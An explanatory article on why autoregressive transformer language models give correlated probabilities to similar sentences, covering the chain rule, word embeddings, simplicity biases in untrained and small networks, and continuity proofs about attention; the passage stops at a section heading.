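# Inductive biases of autoregressive transformers and why similar-looking sentences receive correlated probabilities

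## How a language model assigns probability to a sentence

A language model is a probability distribution over strings of text. It gives every possible string a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. The large language models behind current chatbots are neural networks that learn such a distribution from enormous collections of writing. Most are autoregressive, meaning they generate text from left to right, one piece at a time, with each piece depending on all the pieces before it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes the main alternative, the diffusion model, which starts with a corrupted sequence and repairs many positions in parallel. The network in an autoregressive model is usually a transformer, which at each position combines information from earlier positions, using weights that depend on their content.

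Language models tend to assign correlated probabilities to sentences that look alike. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, and the rest comes from how the network generalises and from the text it was trained on. A model trained on many sentences about cats relies on this correlation to handle sentences about dogs. The correlation can also do harm, for instance when training on a denial makes the model more likely to affirm the claim being denied.

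### From tokens to probabilities

Before the network processes any text, a separate program splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. In the examples below, each word counts as one token.

The network computes a vector, called the hidden embedding, from the tokens so far. Each token in the vocabulary also has its own vector, called its unembedding. To score a candidate for the next position, the model takes the inner product of the two vectors, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. This score is called the token's logit. Logits can be any number, so the softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. For example, if a vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72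 and 1. Their total is about 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Exponentials are always positive, so every token has some probability at every position, and even a garbled string has a nonzero probability. The probabilities at each position add up to 1, so one token's probability can rise only if the combined probability of the others falls by the same amount.

The probability of a longer string follows from the chain rule. For a prompt x and a continuation of three tokens it reads:

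P(y₁ y₂ y₃ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x y₁) × P(y₃ | x y₁ y₂)

The bar means "given". Each factor is one softmax output, which the model computes from the hidden embedding at that point. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) sets out the computation in this form. The chain rule holds for any probability distribution over strings, but an autoregressive model outputs the factors directly, and training adjusts them.

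*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) gives a toy example in which the vocabulary is a single letter, *a*. At each step the model either stops or writes another letter, with equal probability, so the empty string has probability 1/2, "a" has 1/4, "aa" has 1/8, and so on. Longer strings are less probable, and in real text the probabilities shrink very fast. If each of twenty tokens has probability 0.1, the whole string has probability 10⁻²⁰. Researchers therefore mostly work with the logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities, which can be summed over the tokens to get the log-probability of the string.

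A new network starts with random parameters, so its predictions are worthless. Pretraining runs it over a huge body of text and, at each position, changes the parameters slightly to give the actual next token a higher probability. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, class this stage as distribution estimation, since its ideal end point is a copy of the distribution that produced the text. Finetuning comes next. In supervised finetuning, the model trains with the same objective on a much narrower sort of text, instructions and good responses to them. Reward-based tuning then raises the probability of responses that score well with a reward model, usually one trained on human judgements, while a penalty keeps the result from drifting too far from the pretrained distribution. Wagner and Abend point out that rewards are assigned to single responses, not to distributions. Without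 the penalty, the best policy would put all the probability on the top-scoring response. A finetuned chatbot's probabilities are therefore a poor guide to how often people write a given sentence.

### Two sentences with the same opening

The chain rule by itself ties some sentences together. Suppose that after "The door" a model gives "is" a probability of 0.2. After "The door is" it gives "open" 0.1 and "not" 0.05, and after "The door is not" it gives "open" 0.1 again. Then the two continuations have these probabilities:

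- "is open": 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02
- "is not open": 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.001

If training raises the probability of "is" from 0.2 to 0.4 and leaves the later factors unchanged, the probabilities of both continuations double, to 0.04 and 0.002. The affirmative is still twenty times as likely as the negative. In log-probabilities, each rises by about 0.69, the logarithm of 2, and the gap between them stays at about 3.0. The total probability of continuations that begin with any other word falls from 0.8 to 0.6. If they all shrink in proportion, "The door opened" and "The door slammed" each become a quarter less likely.

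The first factor is exactly the same for both sentences because an autoregressive transformer computes each position only from that position and earlier ones. The model performs the same computation on both sentences up to the word "is", so no training procedure could raise the first factor for only one of them.

"The door is open" and "The door is not open" diverge after "is", where "open" and "not" compete for probability. Suppose training on the negative sentence doubles the probability of "is" and also doubles that of "not" after "is", from 0.05 to 0.10. The other words after "is" must then become less likely overall, and "open" falls from 0.1 to about 0.095. The probability of the negative continuation rises fourfold, to 0.004. In this constructed case, the probability of the affirmative continuation also nearly doubles, from 0.02 to about 0.038, because the increase in "is" far outweighs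 the decrease in "open".

Both sentences also end with "open", but it follows "is" in one and "is not" in the other, so its probability is a separate factor in each. The chain rule does not link these two factors, which happen to both equal 0.1 in this example. Whether changing one also changes the other depends on the network.

### Similar sentences with no shared opening

Neural networks carry probability from one context to another, and Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) designed the model in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* to do this. Their starting problem was that almost every sentence is new. A table of the joint probabilities of ten consecutive words, with a vocabulary of 100,000, would need about 10⁵⁰ entries, and no training text could fill more than a tiny fraction of them.

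The standard models of the time, n-grams, counted short runs of words. A trigram model estimates the next word from the two before it, and falls back on shorter runs if it has never seen that pair. It can give a reasonable probability to a new sentence only by combining short runs it has already counted. It treats "cat" and "dog" as no more alike than any other two words. Bengio and colleagues argued that having seen "The cat is walking in the bedroom" should make "A dog was running in a room" almost as likely, because the words that differ play matching roles. The two sentences differ from the first word, so their probabilities also share no factors from a common opening.

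To address this, they gave each word in a vocabulary of about 17,000 a vector of 30 to 100 learned features, and used a neural network to compute the next word's probability from the vectors of the preceding words. Training adjusts the vectors and the network together. Words that occur in similar contexts should end up with similar vectors, and because the network computes a smooth function, a small change in the vectors changes the probability only slightly. Training on one sentence therefore also raises the probability of the many sentences that result from swapping one or more of its words for similar ones.

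Some count-based models could share probability between different words. Class-based n-grams, which Bengio and colleagues used as a benchmark, sorted words into groups and pooled statistics within each group. But a word either belonged to a class or did not, whereas its vector can be close to another word's in one respect and distant in others.

The comparison used perplexity, the geometric average of one divided by the probability that a model gave to each actual next word; lower is better. On the Brown corpus, a collection of about 1.2 million words of varied English, the best n-gram model (a class-based one) had a perplexity of 312 on unseen text. The chosen network reached 252 when its predictions were averaged with those of a trigram model, and the best network on its own reached 268. On about 14 million words of Associated Press news, the gain was much smaller, from 117 to 109, and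 the network took three weeks to train on 40 processors. The results are good evidence that the features helped with unseen text, but only indirect evidence for the neighbour effect, because perplexity measures the total benefit and not how a single sentence affected the probabilities of its neighbours.

Words get similar vectors because they fit the same places in sentences, and opposites often fit the same places. A door can be open or closed, and a patient can be better or worse. To the extent that training gives such words similar vectors, training on a sentence raises the probability of its opposite by the same mechanism that raises the probability of a paraphrase.

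### Where a model's preferences come from

A finite body of text is compatible with countless distributions over sentences, but training must reach just one. Whatever influences which one it reaches is an inductive bias. Gordon and desJardins, in a 1995 article on the selection of biases, start from Tom Mitchell's earlier definition of a bias as any basis for choosing one generalisation over another, apart from agreement with the examples. The smooth function of Bengio and colleagues is a bias in this sense, because the training text contained nothing about the dog in the room.

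An inductive bias is a property of a learner that appears when the data are held fixed. The implicit prior of a trained model is broader and consists of all the preferences over outputs that the model has without instructions about what to prefer. Architecture, training procedure and training data all contribute to this prior.

An architecture's inductive bias can be studied before any training. *Neural Redshift* (2024) examines networks with random weights and treats the functions they compute as a prior that comes with the design. Small design changes also affect trained models. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 6,000 small transformers, with 40 to 120 million parameters, and varied the activation function, a simple curve that transforms the numbers passing through a layer. Of two standard curves,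 one worked better for natural language and code, and the other for mathematics. They then adapted the curves to a particular dataset, froze them and trained new networks with them. Only 128 numbers carried over to the new networks, but curves adapted to the target dataset improved efficiency or final performance on all seven datasets. Curves adapted to mathematics did worse than the standard ones on language and code. Curves adapted to data with scrambled token order worked very poorly, so word frequencies alone can't explain the gains. Whether such a small change matters in much larger models is still an open question. The experiment also doesn't fully separate the effects of architecture and data, because the 128 numbers were part of the architecture in the second stage but were learned from data in the first.

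The training procedure consists of the rule for updating the parameters, the step size, the criterion for stopping and any penalties. Bengio and colleagues, for instance, penalised large weights, and on the Brown corpus they stopped training once performance on a separate validation text no longer improved. Both measures steer the network towards some solutions over others that would fit the training text equally well or better, without adding any information about English.

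Coin flips illustrate the role of training data. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) reports that every model tested favoured heads when asked for the result of a flip, using 50 different wordings of the request. Larger models were not substantially closer to even odds. According to Wagner and Abend, this preference persists even when the prompt specifies a fair coin. Nothing in the design of a transformer obviously favours the word "heads", so the preference probably comes from the training text. But a trained model shows only the combined effect of architecture, training procedure and data, and separating them requires varying one while holding the others fixed. In finetuning, whatever the model learned from its pretraining text becomes part of its inductive bias when it learns from the new examples.

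### Three meanings of "correlated"

People who say that similar sentences get correlated probabilities may have any of three different things in mind.

*Correlation across pairs* measures whether, across many pairs of similar sentences, a fixed model that assigns a high log-probability to the first sentence in a pair also tends to assign a high one to the second. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* why we should expect this correlation between grammatical sentences and faulty versions of them. In their account, a string's probability depends on how probable its message is and on whether the writer expressed that message without error. "He went to the store" is more probable than "Cordelia went to the store" because Cordelia is a rare name, and making the same verb error in both sentences would leave that difference in place.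 The probabilities within a pair are correlated because the two sentences carry nearly the same message.

*Joint movement* refers to how the probability of one sentence changes when the model is trained on another. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) states the general question of how training on one input changes the prediction for a different one. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) relates the answer to how similar the two inputs' gradients are, meaning the directions in which training on each input would move the model's parameters.

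*Similar predictions after similar contexts* refers only to predictions of the next token. A good model should put most of its probability on "Paris" after both "The capital of France is" and the misspelt "The captial of France is". Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) prove in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* that, for a broad class of transformers, changing a small enough proportion of the tokens can change the prediction only slightly, provided that the last token stays the same.

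Evidence for one of these need not be evidence for another. A model that only listed every sentence in a library with its count would show correlation across pairs, because sentences about common subjects are common both with and without mistakes. But it would show no joint movement, because adding one copy of a sentence would raise that sentence's probability and slightly lower all the others. The prompt about France and its misspelt version lead to nearly the same predictions, although the prompts themselves, as strings, differ greatly in probability. We can also see that the doubled continuations of "The door" moved together without computing any statistic over many pairs.

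### What people write and what is true

All the probabilities so far are string probabilities, which estimate how likely a piece of text is to appear. They are not degrees of belief in what the text says. The continuations in "The door is open" and "The door is not open" had probabilities of 0.02 and 0.001, which add up to 0.021. After training, they added up to 0.042. Degrees of belief could not change this way, because the probabilities that a claim is true and that it is false must add up to 1, so one can rise only if the other falls. The string probabilities of a statement and its denial can both rise because they are two strings among billions, and unrelated text loses probability instead. *Are language models rational?* (2024) makes the same distinction in philosophical terms, between a model's probabilities for the next token and the strength of a belief.

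Wagner and Abend use a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time to show that the probability a model assigns to a word can mean different things depending on the model's task. A model that imitates writing will say "heads" as often as writers do in that context, regardless of the coin's bias. A model whose task is to guess the next flip correctly should say "heads" with a probability of 1. Only a model asked for the odds should give 60 percent, and it should state them in its answer, which is the method Wagner and Abend recommend. Their argument does not establish how accurate the stated odds will be.

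Even a model that imitated text perfectly would not reproduce the frequencies of events, because people don't report events in proportion to how often they happen. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) describes this reporting bias: writers take ordinary facts for granted and dwell on the unusual. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow. An event's probability is also split among the different ways of wording it, such as "heads" and "the coin landed on heads". High token probability also doesn't mean that an answer is correct. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), which deals with mathematical questions, notes that an answer's tokens may be highly likely given incorrect reasoning.

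Denials also have a reporting bias. Laurence Horn and Heinrich Wansing write in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) that a negation typically denies something that someone relevant to the conversation has claimed or at least considered. They cite experiments in which people found a negative sentence easier to process when the idea it denied was plausible, as in "The whale is not a fish". "The whale is not a bird" is just as true but probably appears in print far less often. A denial also repeats most of what it denies, as in Richard Nixon's "I am not a crook", an example from Horn and Wansing's *Notes to Negation*.

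The probabilities of a statement and its negation may both rise for good reason. Suppose a rumour spreads that a bank is insolvent. Some articles repeat it and others quote the bank's denial, so "The bank is insolvent" and "The bank is not insolvent" both become much more common than they were a month earlier. A model trained on this month's news should assign a higher probability to both sentences, because raising only one would make it a worse model of what people write.

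The rise is unwanted when the model's answer about the bank shifts with it. *Are language models rational?* discusses a simple way to get such an answer, which is to ask whether the claim is true and take the probability that the next token is "yes". This is still a next-token probability, and by Wagner and Abend's argument it reflects the choice of a good response more than the odds of the event. But unlike the probability of the bare sentence, it is the probability of an answer to a question about the bank. If the model has trained only on reliable reports that the bank is not insolvent, the string "The bank is insolvent" may well become more probable because it shares their wording, which need not be harmful. The probability of "yes" should fall, however, and tests of negation look for cases in which it rises.

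## Experiments on untrained and small transformers: a preference for simple outputs

Some of the correlation between the probabilities of similar sentences may come from the network itself, before any training. Random weights produce some kinds of function much more often than others. If the common functions are simple, the network starts training with a simplicity bias, a tendency towards simple functions or simple outputs. Researchers have measured this bias in several ways, which differ mainly in how they define simplicity.

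### What untrained networks write

The most general definition is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program, in some fixed language, that outputs a given string. A string of a hundred zeros is simple because a very short program can print it. A record of a hundred coin flips usually has no description shorter than the record itself. Simple strings are rare because there are few short programs. At most one in 512 bit strings of any given length has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string. No procedure can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, so experiments need a substitute measure.

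In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) defined the complexity of a sequence as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. Their sequences used two arbitrary tokens, which we can call 0 and 1. By this measure 0000000000 has complexity 1, 0101010101 has complexity 2, and most sequences of ten tokens have a complexity close to 10. They gave GPT-2, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019, random weights and generated one sequence of ten tokens, then drew new weights and repeated this a million times. There are only 1,024 such sequences, so coin flips would have produced each of them about 1,000 times. Instead, the probability of a sequence fell exponentially as its complexity rose. These networks had seen no text, so repetitive training text may not be the only reason that trained language models often get stuck repeating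 themselves.

Goldblum and colleagues then generated 100,000 sequences of 100 tokens from each of several sources. Coin flips had an average complexity of 98.36. The averages for GPT-2 were:

| Size of GPT-2 | Random weights | After pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 98.00 | 60.81 |
| Medium | 97.99 | 48.41 |
| Large | 98.00 | 46.34 |

The untrained networks differ from coin flips by less than half a percent. This difference is easily statistically significant, but almost any difference would be with samples this large. Pretraining lowers the average by 38 to 53 percent, so most of a trained model's preference for repetition comes from training. Its low-rank structure (a large table of predictions built from a few shared patterns) also comes from training, since untrained networks lack it.

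Simple sequences can have an exponential advantage even when the average shifts only slightly. Suppose a network repeats its previous token 60 percent of the time. A particular run of ten identical tokens is then about five times as likely as it would be with coin flips. For a run of a hundred, the factor is about 70 million, but the run is still so improbable that nobody would ever see one, and the average hardly moves.

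*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) suggests where the repetition may come from. The experiment fed random sequences to untrained networks built like GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 (a later model from Meta) and recorded the top prediction for the next token. The same token was the top prediction for many different inputs, whereas unbiased networks would have spread their predictions roughly evenly over the vocabulary. This happened more with longer inputs and larger networks. A network that favours one token whatever the input will also tend to repeat it. It makes similar predictions after similar contexts only because it does so after nearly all contexts, and training has to teach it which differences between contexts matter.

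Repetition is a crude measure of simplicity, since the sequence 0000011111 gets the maximum complexity of 10 even though a very short program can print it. For the pretrained model GPT-3, Goldblum and colleagues used a richer measure, in which the complexity of a number sequence is the length of the shortest arithmetic formula that generates it. The formula (2 + *i*) × *i*, for example, generates 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence again fell exponentially with complexity, and the largest version of the model favoured simple sequences more than the smallest did. But sequences with short formulas are also common in mathematical writing, so GPT-3 may have learned this preference from its training text.

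If a model gave each string a probability of roughly 2 to the power of minus its Kolmogorov complexity, similar sentences would get related probabilities. A program that outputs "The door is open" needs only a short extra instruction, such as "insert *not* after the third word", to output the negation instead. The complexities of the two sentences therefore can't differ by much more than the length of that instruction. This constraint is loose, because an instruction of 20 bits would still allow one sentence to be a million times as probable as the other. The argument thus leaves most of the correlation across real pairs unexplained.

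### Functions that ignore small changes

Simplicity can also be measured by how much a small change to the input affects the output. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) studied functions that take a string of bits and return one of two answers. The sensitivity of such a function is the probability that flipping one randomly chosen bit of a random input changes the answer. With 40 bits, a function that returns the first bit has a sensitivity of 1/40. Parity, which says whether the number of ones is odd or even, has a sensitivity of 1, because every flip changes the answer. A function with randomly assigned answers has a sensitivity of about 1/2. If a network computes a function of low sensitivity, inputs that differ in one place usually get the same output.

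Bhattamishra and colleagues compared the transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and updates a memory as it goes. The transformers read the whole string at once, so they were not autoregressive. When the weights were drawn uniformly at random between −10 and 10, the transformers mostly had very low sensitivity, and the LSTMs had clearly more, though still less than random functions. With the much smaller starting weights used in practice, both had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was only somewhat lower.

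A network's bias before training should arguably affect which function it learns. If we drew random weights repeatedly until a network fit all the training examples, the functions that fit and are common among random networks would turn up most often. Networks aren't trained this way, but Bhattamishra and colleagues cite earlier evidence that ordinary training reaches different functions in about the same proportions as this random sampling. If that holds for transformers, a bias towards low sensitivity at initialization should remain after training.

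To test this, they trained both kinds of network on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels. The labels followed no rule, so a trained network's answers on other strings reflected its own bias. Sensitivity rose gradually during training in both kinds of network. By the time they fitted every example, the transformers had learned functions of lower sensitivity than the LSTMs had.

The same bias seemed to help or hurt depending on the task. On the parity of just 4 bits out of 40, a function with a sensitivity of 0.1, transformers learned the rule from 30,000 examples and applied it to new strings almost perfectly, even when 5 to 20 percent of the training labels were wrong. LSTMs memorised the examples and did little better than guessing on new ones. However, LSTMs easily learned the parity of all 40 bits, while transformers struggled, a difficulty that proofs about sensitivity to single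 tokens help to explain. Bhattamishra and colleagues do not directly credit the sensitivity bias for the success on 4 bits, since they could not say how either network arrived at its solution. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) examines errors in the input bits instead of the labels. With these errors, the bias could keep transformers from learning functions that a learner biased towards high sensitivity might in principle learn. LSTMs generally failed as well.

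Negation is more like parity than like the first-bit function, because one "not" reverses what a sentence claims and a second can reverse it back. A learner that starts from functions where single tokens rarely matter would need more evidence to treat "not" as decisive than to treat it as one more word. This is only an analogy, and the experiments on real language do not strengthen it. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained models to tell praise from criticism in two collections of film reviews. Sensitivity rose during training, but transformers did not end up less sensitive than LSTMs. The two also performed about equally on artificial tasks with strings of varying length.

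### Word frequencies first, longer patterns later

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, found a related order of learning in language models, which learn short-range statistics first. They measured how well Pythia models, saved at many points during training, predicted two kinds of artificial text generated from statistics of their training data. Pythia is a family of transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. In unigram text, each token appears with its overall frequency, regardless of what comes before. In bigram text, each token depends only on the one before it.

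The models' error on both kinds of text fell sharply at first, reaching a low point between training steps 64 and 256, sooner on unigram text than on bigram text. It then rose until about step 1,024, by which time the models had begun to rely on longer patterns, which real text has and the artificial text lacks. After that it fell again, at least in the larger models, and eventually dropped below the first low point. Belrose and colleagues attribute this second fall to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt without changing the weights. Early in training, the largest model predicted late tokens in an artificial sequence no better than early ones. After about step 8,000, it predicted late tokens better than early ones, as would be expected if it used the earlier tokens to identify the kind of text. The researchers present this as correlational evidence because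 they did not test whether the error would stay high with in-context learning switched off.

Counting longer runs of tokens becomes impractical because most long runs occur only once or never. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, avoided this problem by using a special transformer that can capture joint effects among only a limited number of tokens. The limit rises with depth, from 3 tokens with two layers to 9 with four and 33 with six. They trained these models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and used them to produce altered copies of the stories, called clones. One passage from the two-layer model reads "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball". Neighbouring words nearly fit together, but the sentence as a whole doesn't make sense.

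Rende and colleagues next trained ordinary transformers on the original stories and tested them on the clones during training. For a transformer that fills in missing words, performance on the 3-token clone stopped improving after about 10,000 steps, and on the 9-token clone after about 30,000. On the 33-token clone, it was still improving when training ended at 100,000 steps. The order was the same for a small autoregressive transformer, whose error on the simpler clones levelled off within the first 500 steps. The clones are approximations, and the researchers can't rule out leftover correlations from the way they sampled them. But the Pythia experiment used a very different method and gave the same order.

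This order matters for similar sentences because a model that has learned only short-range statistics can't connect a "not" with anything that comes much later. Take a model that uses just the two preceding words, and compare "The door is open so the cat can leave" with "The door is not open so the cat can leave". Let "open" and "not" have the same probabilities as in the earlier example about the door, and suppose that "so" has a probability of 0.02 after both "is open" and "not open". The parts that differ are then:

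- without "not": 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002
- with "not": 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0001

Every later word has the same two words before it in both sentences, so the remaining factors are equal and the sentence without "not" is 20 times as probable. The ratio would be the same if both sentences ended in "the cat must wait", because the model's probabilities for what the cat does don't depend on whether the door is open.

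If training this model on "The door is not open so the cat must wait" doubles the probability of "must" after "the cat", it also doubles the same factor in "The door is open so the cat must wait". A change that makes sense for a closed door is thus applied to an open one. To choose correctly between "can" and "must", the model would have to use the word "not", five words back. Even a 5-gram model would fail, because it uses only the four preceding words.

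A transformer passes through this stage quickly, but traces of it remain. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, predicted the log-probabilities that models gave to individual words from each word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. Early in training, when frequency mattered most, these three quantities explained 86 to 98 percent of the variation, depending on the model. That share then dropped, most in the largest models, but after the first few dozen steps it never fell below half. Models also kept giving frequent words more probability than would be expected from the 5-gram statistics.

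The similarity measure compares a word with the average vector of the words before it, and adding one "not" to a context of ten words changes that average only a little. To the extent that a model's predictions follow such an average, they will be nearly the same with and without the "not". But the three quantities leave up to half of the variation in the largest models unexplained, and the unexplained part could well include the ability to take a distant "not" into account.

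*Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) also presents evidence against a simple progression from local to general patterns. It describes models trained on an artificial language whose words fall into broad categories with narrower ones inside them. Early in training, the models systematically predicted sequences they had never seen and treated all the words in a broad category alike, rather than learning the narrow categories first and merging them later. The study concludes that very local dependencies are not among the first generalisations such models make.

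This conflicts with the idea that models must assemble small pieces before they can learn grammar. It conflicts less with a preference for simplicity, because one rule for a broad category is simpler than separate rules for its parts. For similar sentences, both accounts predict that a model begins by ignoring distinctions it will need later, whether it starts from word pairs or from broad categories. An artificial language may exaggerate the effect, since its categories are much cleaner than those of English.

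### Choosing the simplest explanation of a prompt

In *In-Context Occam's Razor*, Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) studied whether trained transformers also prefer simple explanations of the text in a prompt. They trained small transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on a fixed number of preceding ones. The next symbol depends on the last symbol in an order-1 chain and on the last three in an order-3 chain. Any order-1 chain can also be described as an order-3 chain in which the earlier two of those three symbols have no effect, so a sequence from an order-1 chain is always compatible with both explanations.

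Half of the training sequences came from chains of order 1 and half from chains of order 3, with new random chains each time. When tested on unseen chains, the transformer predicted the next symbol from statistics based on the last three symbols for order-3 sequences and on only the last symbol for order-1 sequences, even though the more flexible order-3 explanation could have handled both. A preference for order 1 is also a preference for treating similar contexts alike, because an order-1 explanation gives the same prediction after any two contexts that end in the same symbol.

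Deora and colleagues explain the choice with Bayesian statistics. For an alphabet of V symbols and a sequence X of length T, the log-probability of the sequence under order *s* is approximately:

log P(X | *s*) ≈ (how well order *s* fits X) − ½ V^*s* (V − 1) log T

The second term is a penalty that grows with the number of transition probabilities to estimate. With three symbols and a sequence of 300, the penalty is about 17 for order 1 and about 154 for order 3, so the order-3 explanation wins only if its fit is better by more than 137. On a sequence from an order-1 chain, order 3 fits hardly any better, so order 1 wins. On a sequence from an order-3 chain, order 3's advantage in fit grows in proportion to the sequence's length, while the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the length, so order 3 wins once the sequence is long enough.

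The penalty arises only if the model treats both orders as possible, which it has to learn from its training data. When Deora and colleagues trained transformers only on order-3 chains, the preference for simple explanations disappeared, and the models kept using the last three symbols even when given order-1 sequences. A similar experiment, in which models fit linear relationships with more or fewer variables, gave the same result. This is strong evidence that the preference is not built into the transformer, because only the training data changed.

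Deora and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a large pretrained model. Each prompt contained strings of five to seven bits with labels that fitted two rules equally well: copy the first bit, or take the majority of three particular bits. When the rules disagreed on a new string, GPT-4 tended to follow the simpler one. If the examples fitted only the majority rule, its answers agreed more with that rule. They suggest that the preference for simplicity may be inherent to transformers trained on a variety of tasks. But they used only 50 prompts per condition. The simple rule also always concerned the first bit, so a habit of copying the bit in that position would have produced the same preference.

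### Architecture against data

These findings have led some researchers to conclude that the data and the task matter more than the architecture. The best evidence is a comparison by Michaelov and colleagues, who trained three kinds of network on the same web text in the same order: a transformer, a modern recurrent network called RWKV, and Mamba, which carries information forward in a compressed state. They trained six versions of each from different random weights. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities of any two models had a correlation of at least 0.93, whether or not they shared an architecture. The predictions of all the models first tracked word frequencies, then longer and longer n-grams. Transformers of other sizes, including some trained on different text, went through the same phases, but at different steps. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word may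 be the decisive factor.

*The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) had already reported that neural language models learn grammatical phenomena in a stable order across architectures, sizes and training sets. Models based on 5-gram counts followed a very different order, so the order depends on the kind of learner as well as the text. All the networks in these comparisons learn by making small adjustments to many shared parameters, so comparing them cannot reveal a bias that comes from learning in this way. The evidence supports the claim that replacing a transformer with another modern network changes little. The comparison across architectures also covers only small networks, with 130 to 169 million parameters and about two billion tokens of training text, and it measures average behaviour on ordinary words. Two models could agree closely on that measure and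 still differ on rare constructions such as double negatives.

Goldblum and colleagues give architecture a larger role. They argue that many kinds of real data have low complexity, that neural networks prefer low complexity too, and that a single flexible architecture can therefore work for very different purposes. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how far this claim holds. They adapted activation curves to one dataset at a time, as in their other study, this time including tasks such as adding numbers, copying sequences and checking whether parentheses balance.

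The adapted networks did much better than standard transformers on these exercises, and they learned addition two to three times as fast. But the improvements rarely carried over, and a network with curves adapted to one exercise often did worse than a standard transformer on another. On datasets of English and computer code, adaptation brought only small gains, and it mattered little which of these datasets the curves came from. Teney and colleagues conclude that standard transformers are already close to a good design for language, less so for code, and poorly suited to exact algorithms. One set of biases may therefore work for most text, but the results suggest that it would not be best for everything. The researchers acknowledge that their networks were tiny by current standards and that such differences may vanish with more data.

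The training data can also change the order of learning without a change in architecture. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes a method that first trains a small model briefly to find which examples it learns late. Training the main model with extra copies or rewordings of those examples made it learn easy and difficult features at a more even pace and lowered its error on new text. In principle, the method could give more weight to sentences in which a distant "not" decides how the text continues, if the small model learns them late.

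## Proofs that similar contexts lead to similar predictions

A proof can cover every transformer of a given design, whatever text it trained on, while an experiment on a small network only shows how that network behaved. Several proofs show that similar contexts lead to similar predictions, and they all start from the fact that attention computes an average.

### How averaging dilutes one token

In an attention layer, each position assigns a score to every position it can attend to. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the layer takes the weighted average of the vectors at those positions. With equal weights, replacing one token out of 1,000 moves the average by a thousandth of the difference between the old vector and the new one. If the scores are bounded, unequal weights can increase this effect only by a bounded factor.

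*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proves that in a text of n tokens, replacing any token but the last changes the final vector at the last position by at most C/n, where C is a constant that depends on the network's weights. The last token is an exception because its vector also reaches the output by a route that bypasses attention. Recurrent networks such as LSTMs have no such limit, since one changed token can alter their memory for the rest of the text.

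Hahn's bound applies to encoders, which are transformers where every position draws on the whole text. In an autoregressive transformer, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, a restriction known as causal masking. So the first token is the entire context at position 1, half of it at position 2 and a third at position 3. Replacing it can considerably change the vectors at all the early positions, and the next layer averages over those vectors too.

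### The continuity theorem

Pasten and colleagues found a way around this difficulty. Their continuity theorem applies to any autoregressive transformer with a compact positional encoding. The positional encoding is the set of numbers that represent where each token stands, and it is compact if these numbers stay within fixed limits however long the text becomes. Two standard encodings, sinusoidal and rotary, meet this condition. The theorem reads:

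For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, if two contexts have the same length and last token and differ in at most a fraction δ of their positions, then each token's probability of coming next differs by at most ε between them.

The value of δ depends on the model and on ε, but not on the length of the text, so twice as many tokens can change in a text twice as long and the guarantee still holds.

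The proof goes through the network layer by layer and allows the vectors near the beginning of the text to change a lot. If we replace the first two tokens of a 1,000-token text, the replaced tokens make up the whole context at position 2 and a fifth of it at position 10, but at most 4 percent from position 50 onwards. So after one layer, the vectors at roughly 95 percent of positions, including the last, have changed only a little. The next layer therefore starts with a few badly affected positions among many nearly unchanged ones, and the same argument applies to it.

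But the share of badly affected positions has grown from 0.2 percent to about 5 percent. To keep the change in the final prediction within ε, the proof requires a much smaller share of replaced tokens at the start, and each additional layer makes this requirement stricter. The theorem shows that a suitable δ exists for every model but gives no useful estimate of its size.

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, derived an explicit formula for autoregressive transformers with rotary encoding. In a model with L layers, replacing one token other than the last changes the output by at most

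C × (ln n)^(L−1) / n

where C depends on the model. The logarithms come from the early positions. After the first layer, a replaced first token has moved the vector at position *j* by about 1/*j*. The second layer averages these shifts, and since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n is roughly ln n, the average is roughly (ln n)/n. Each further layer can add another factor of ln n. Qiao and colleagues also constructed transformers that reach this bound up to a constant factor, so no general proof could improve on its rate. It describes the very long run, however. For a model with 32 layers, (ln n)³¹/n keeps rising until n is about 29 trillion, and only then starts to fall.

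### Sequences that one model cannot learn together

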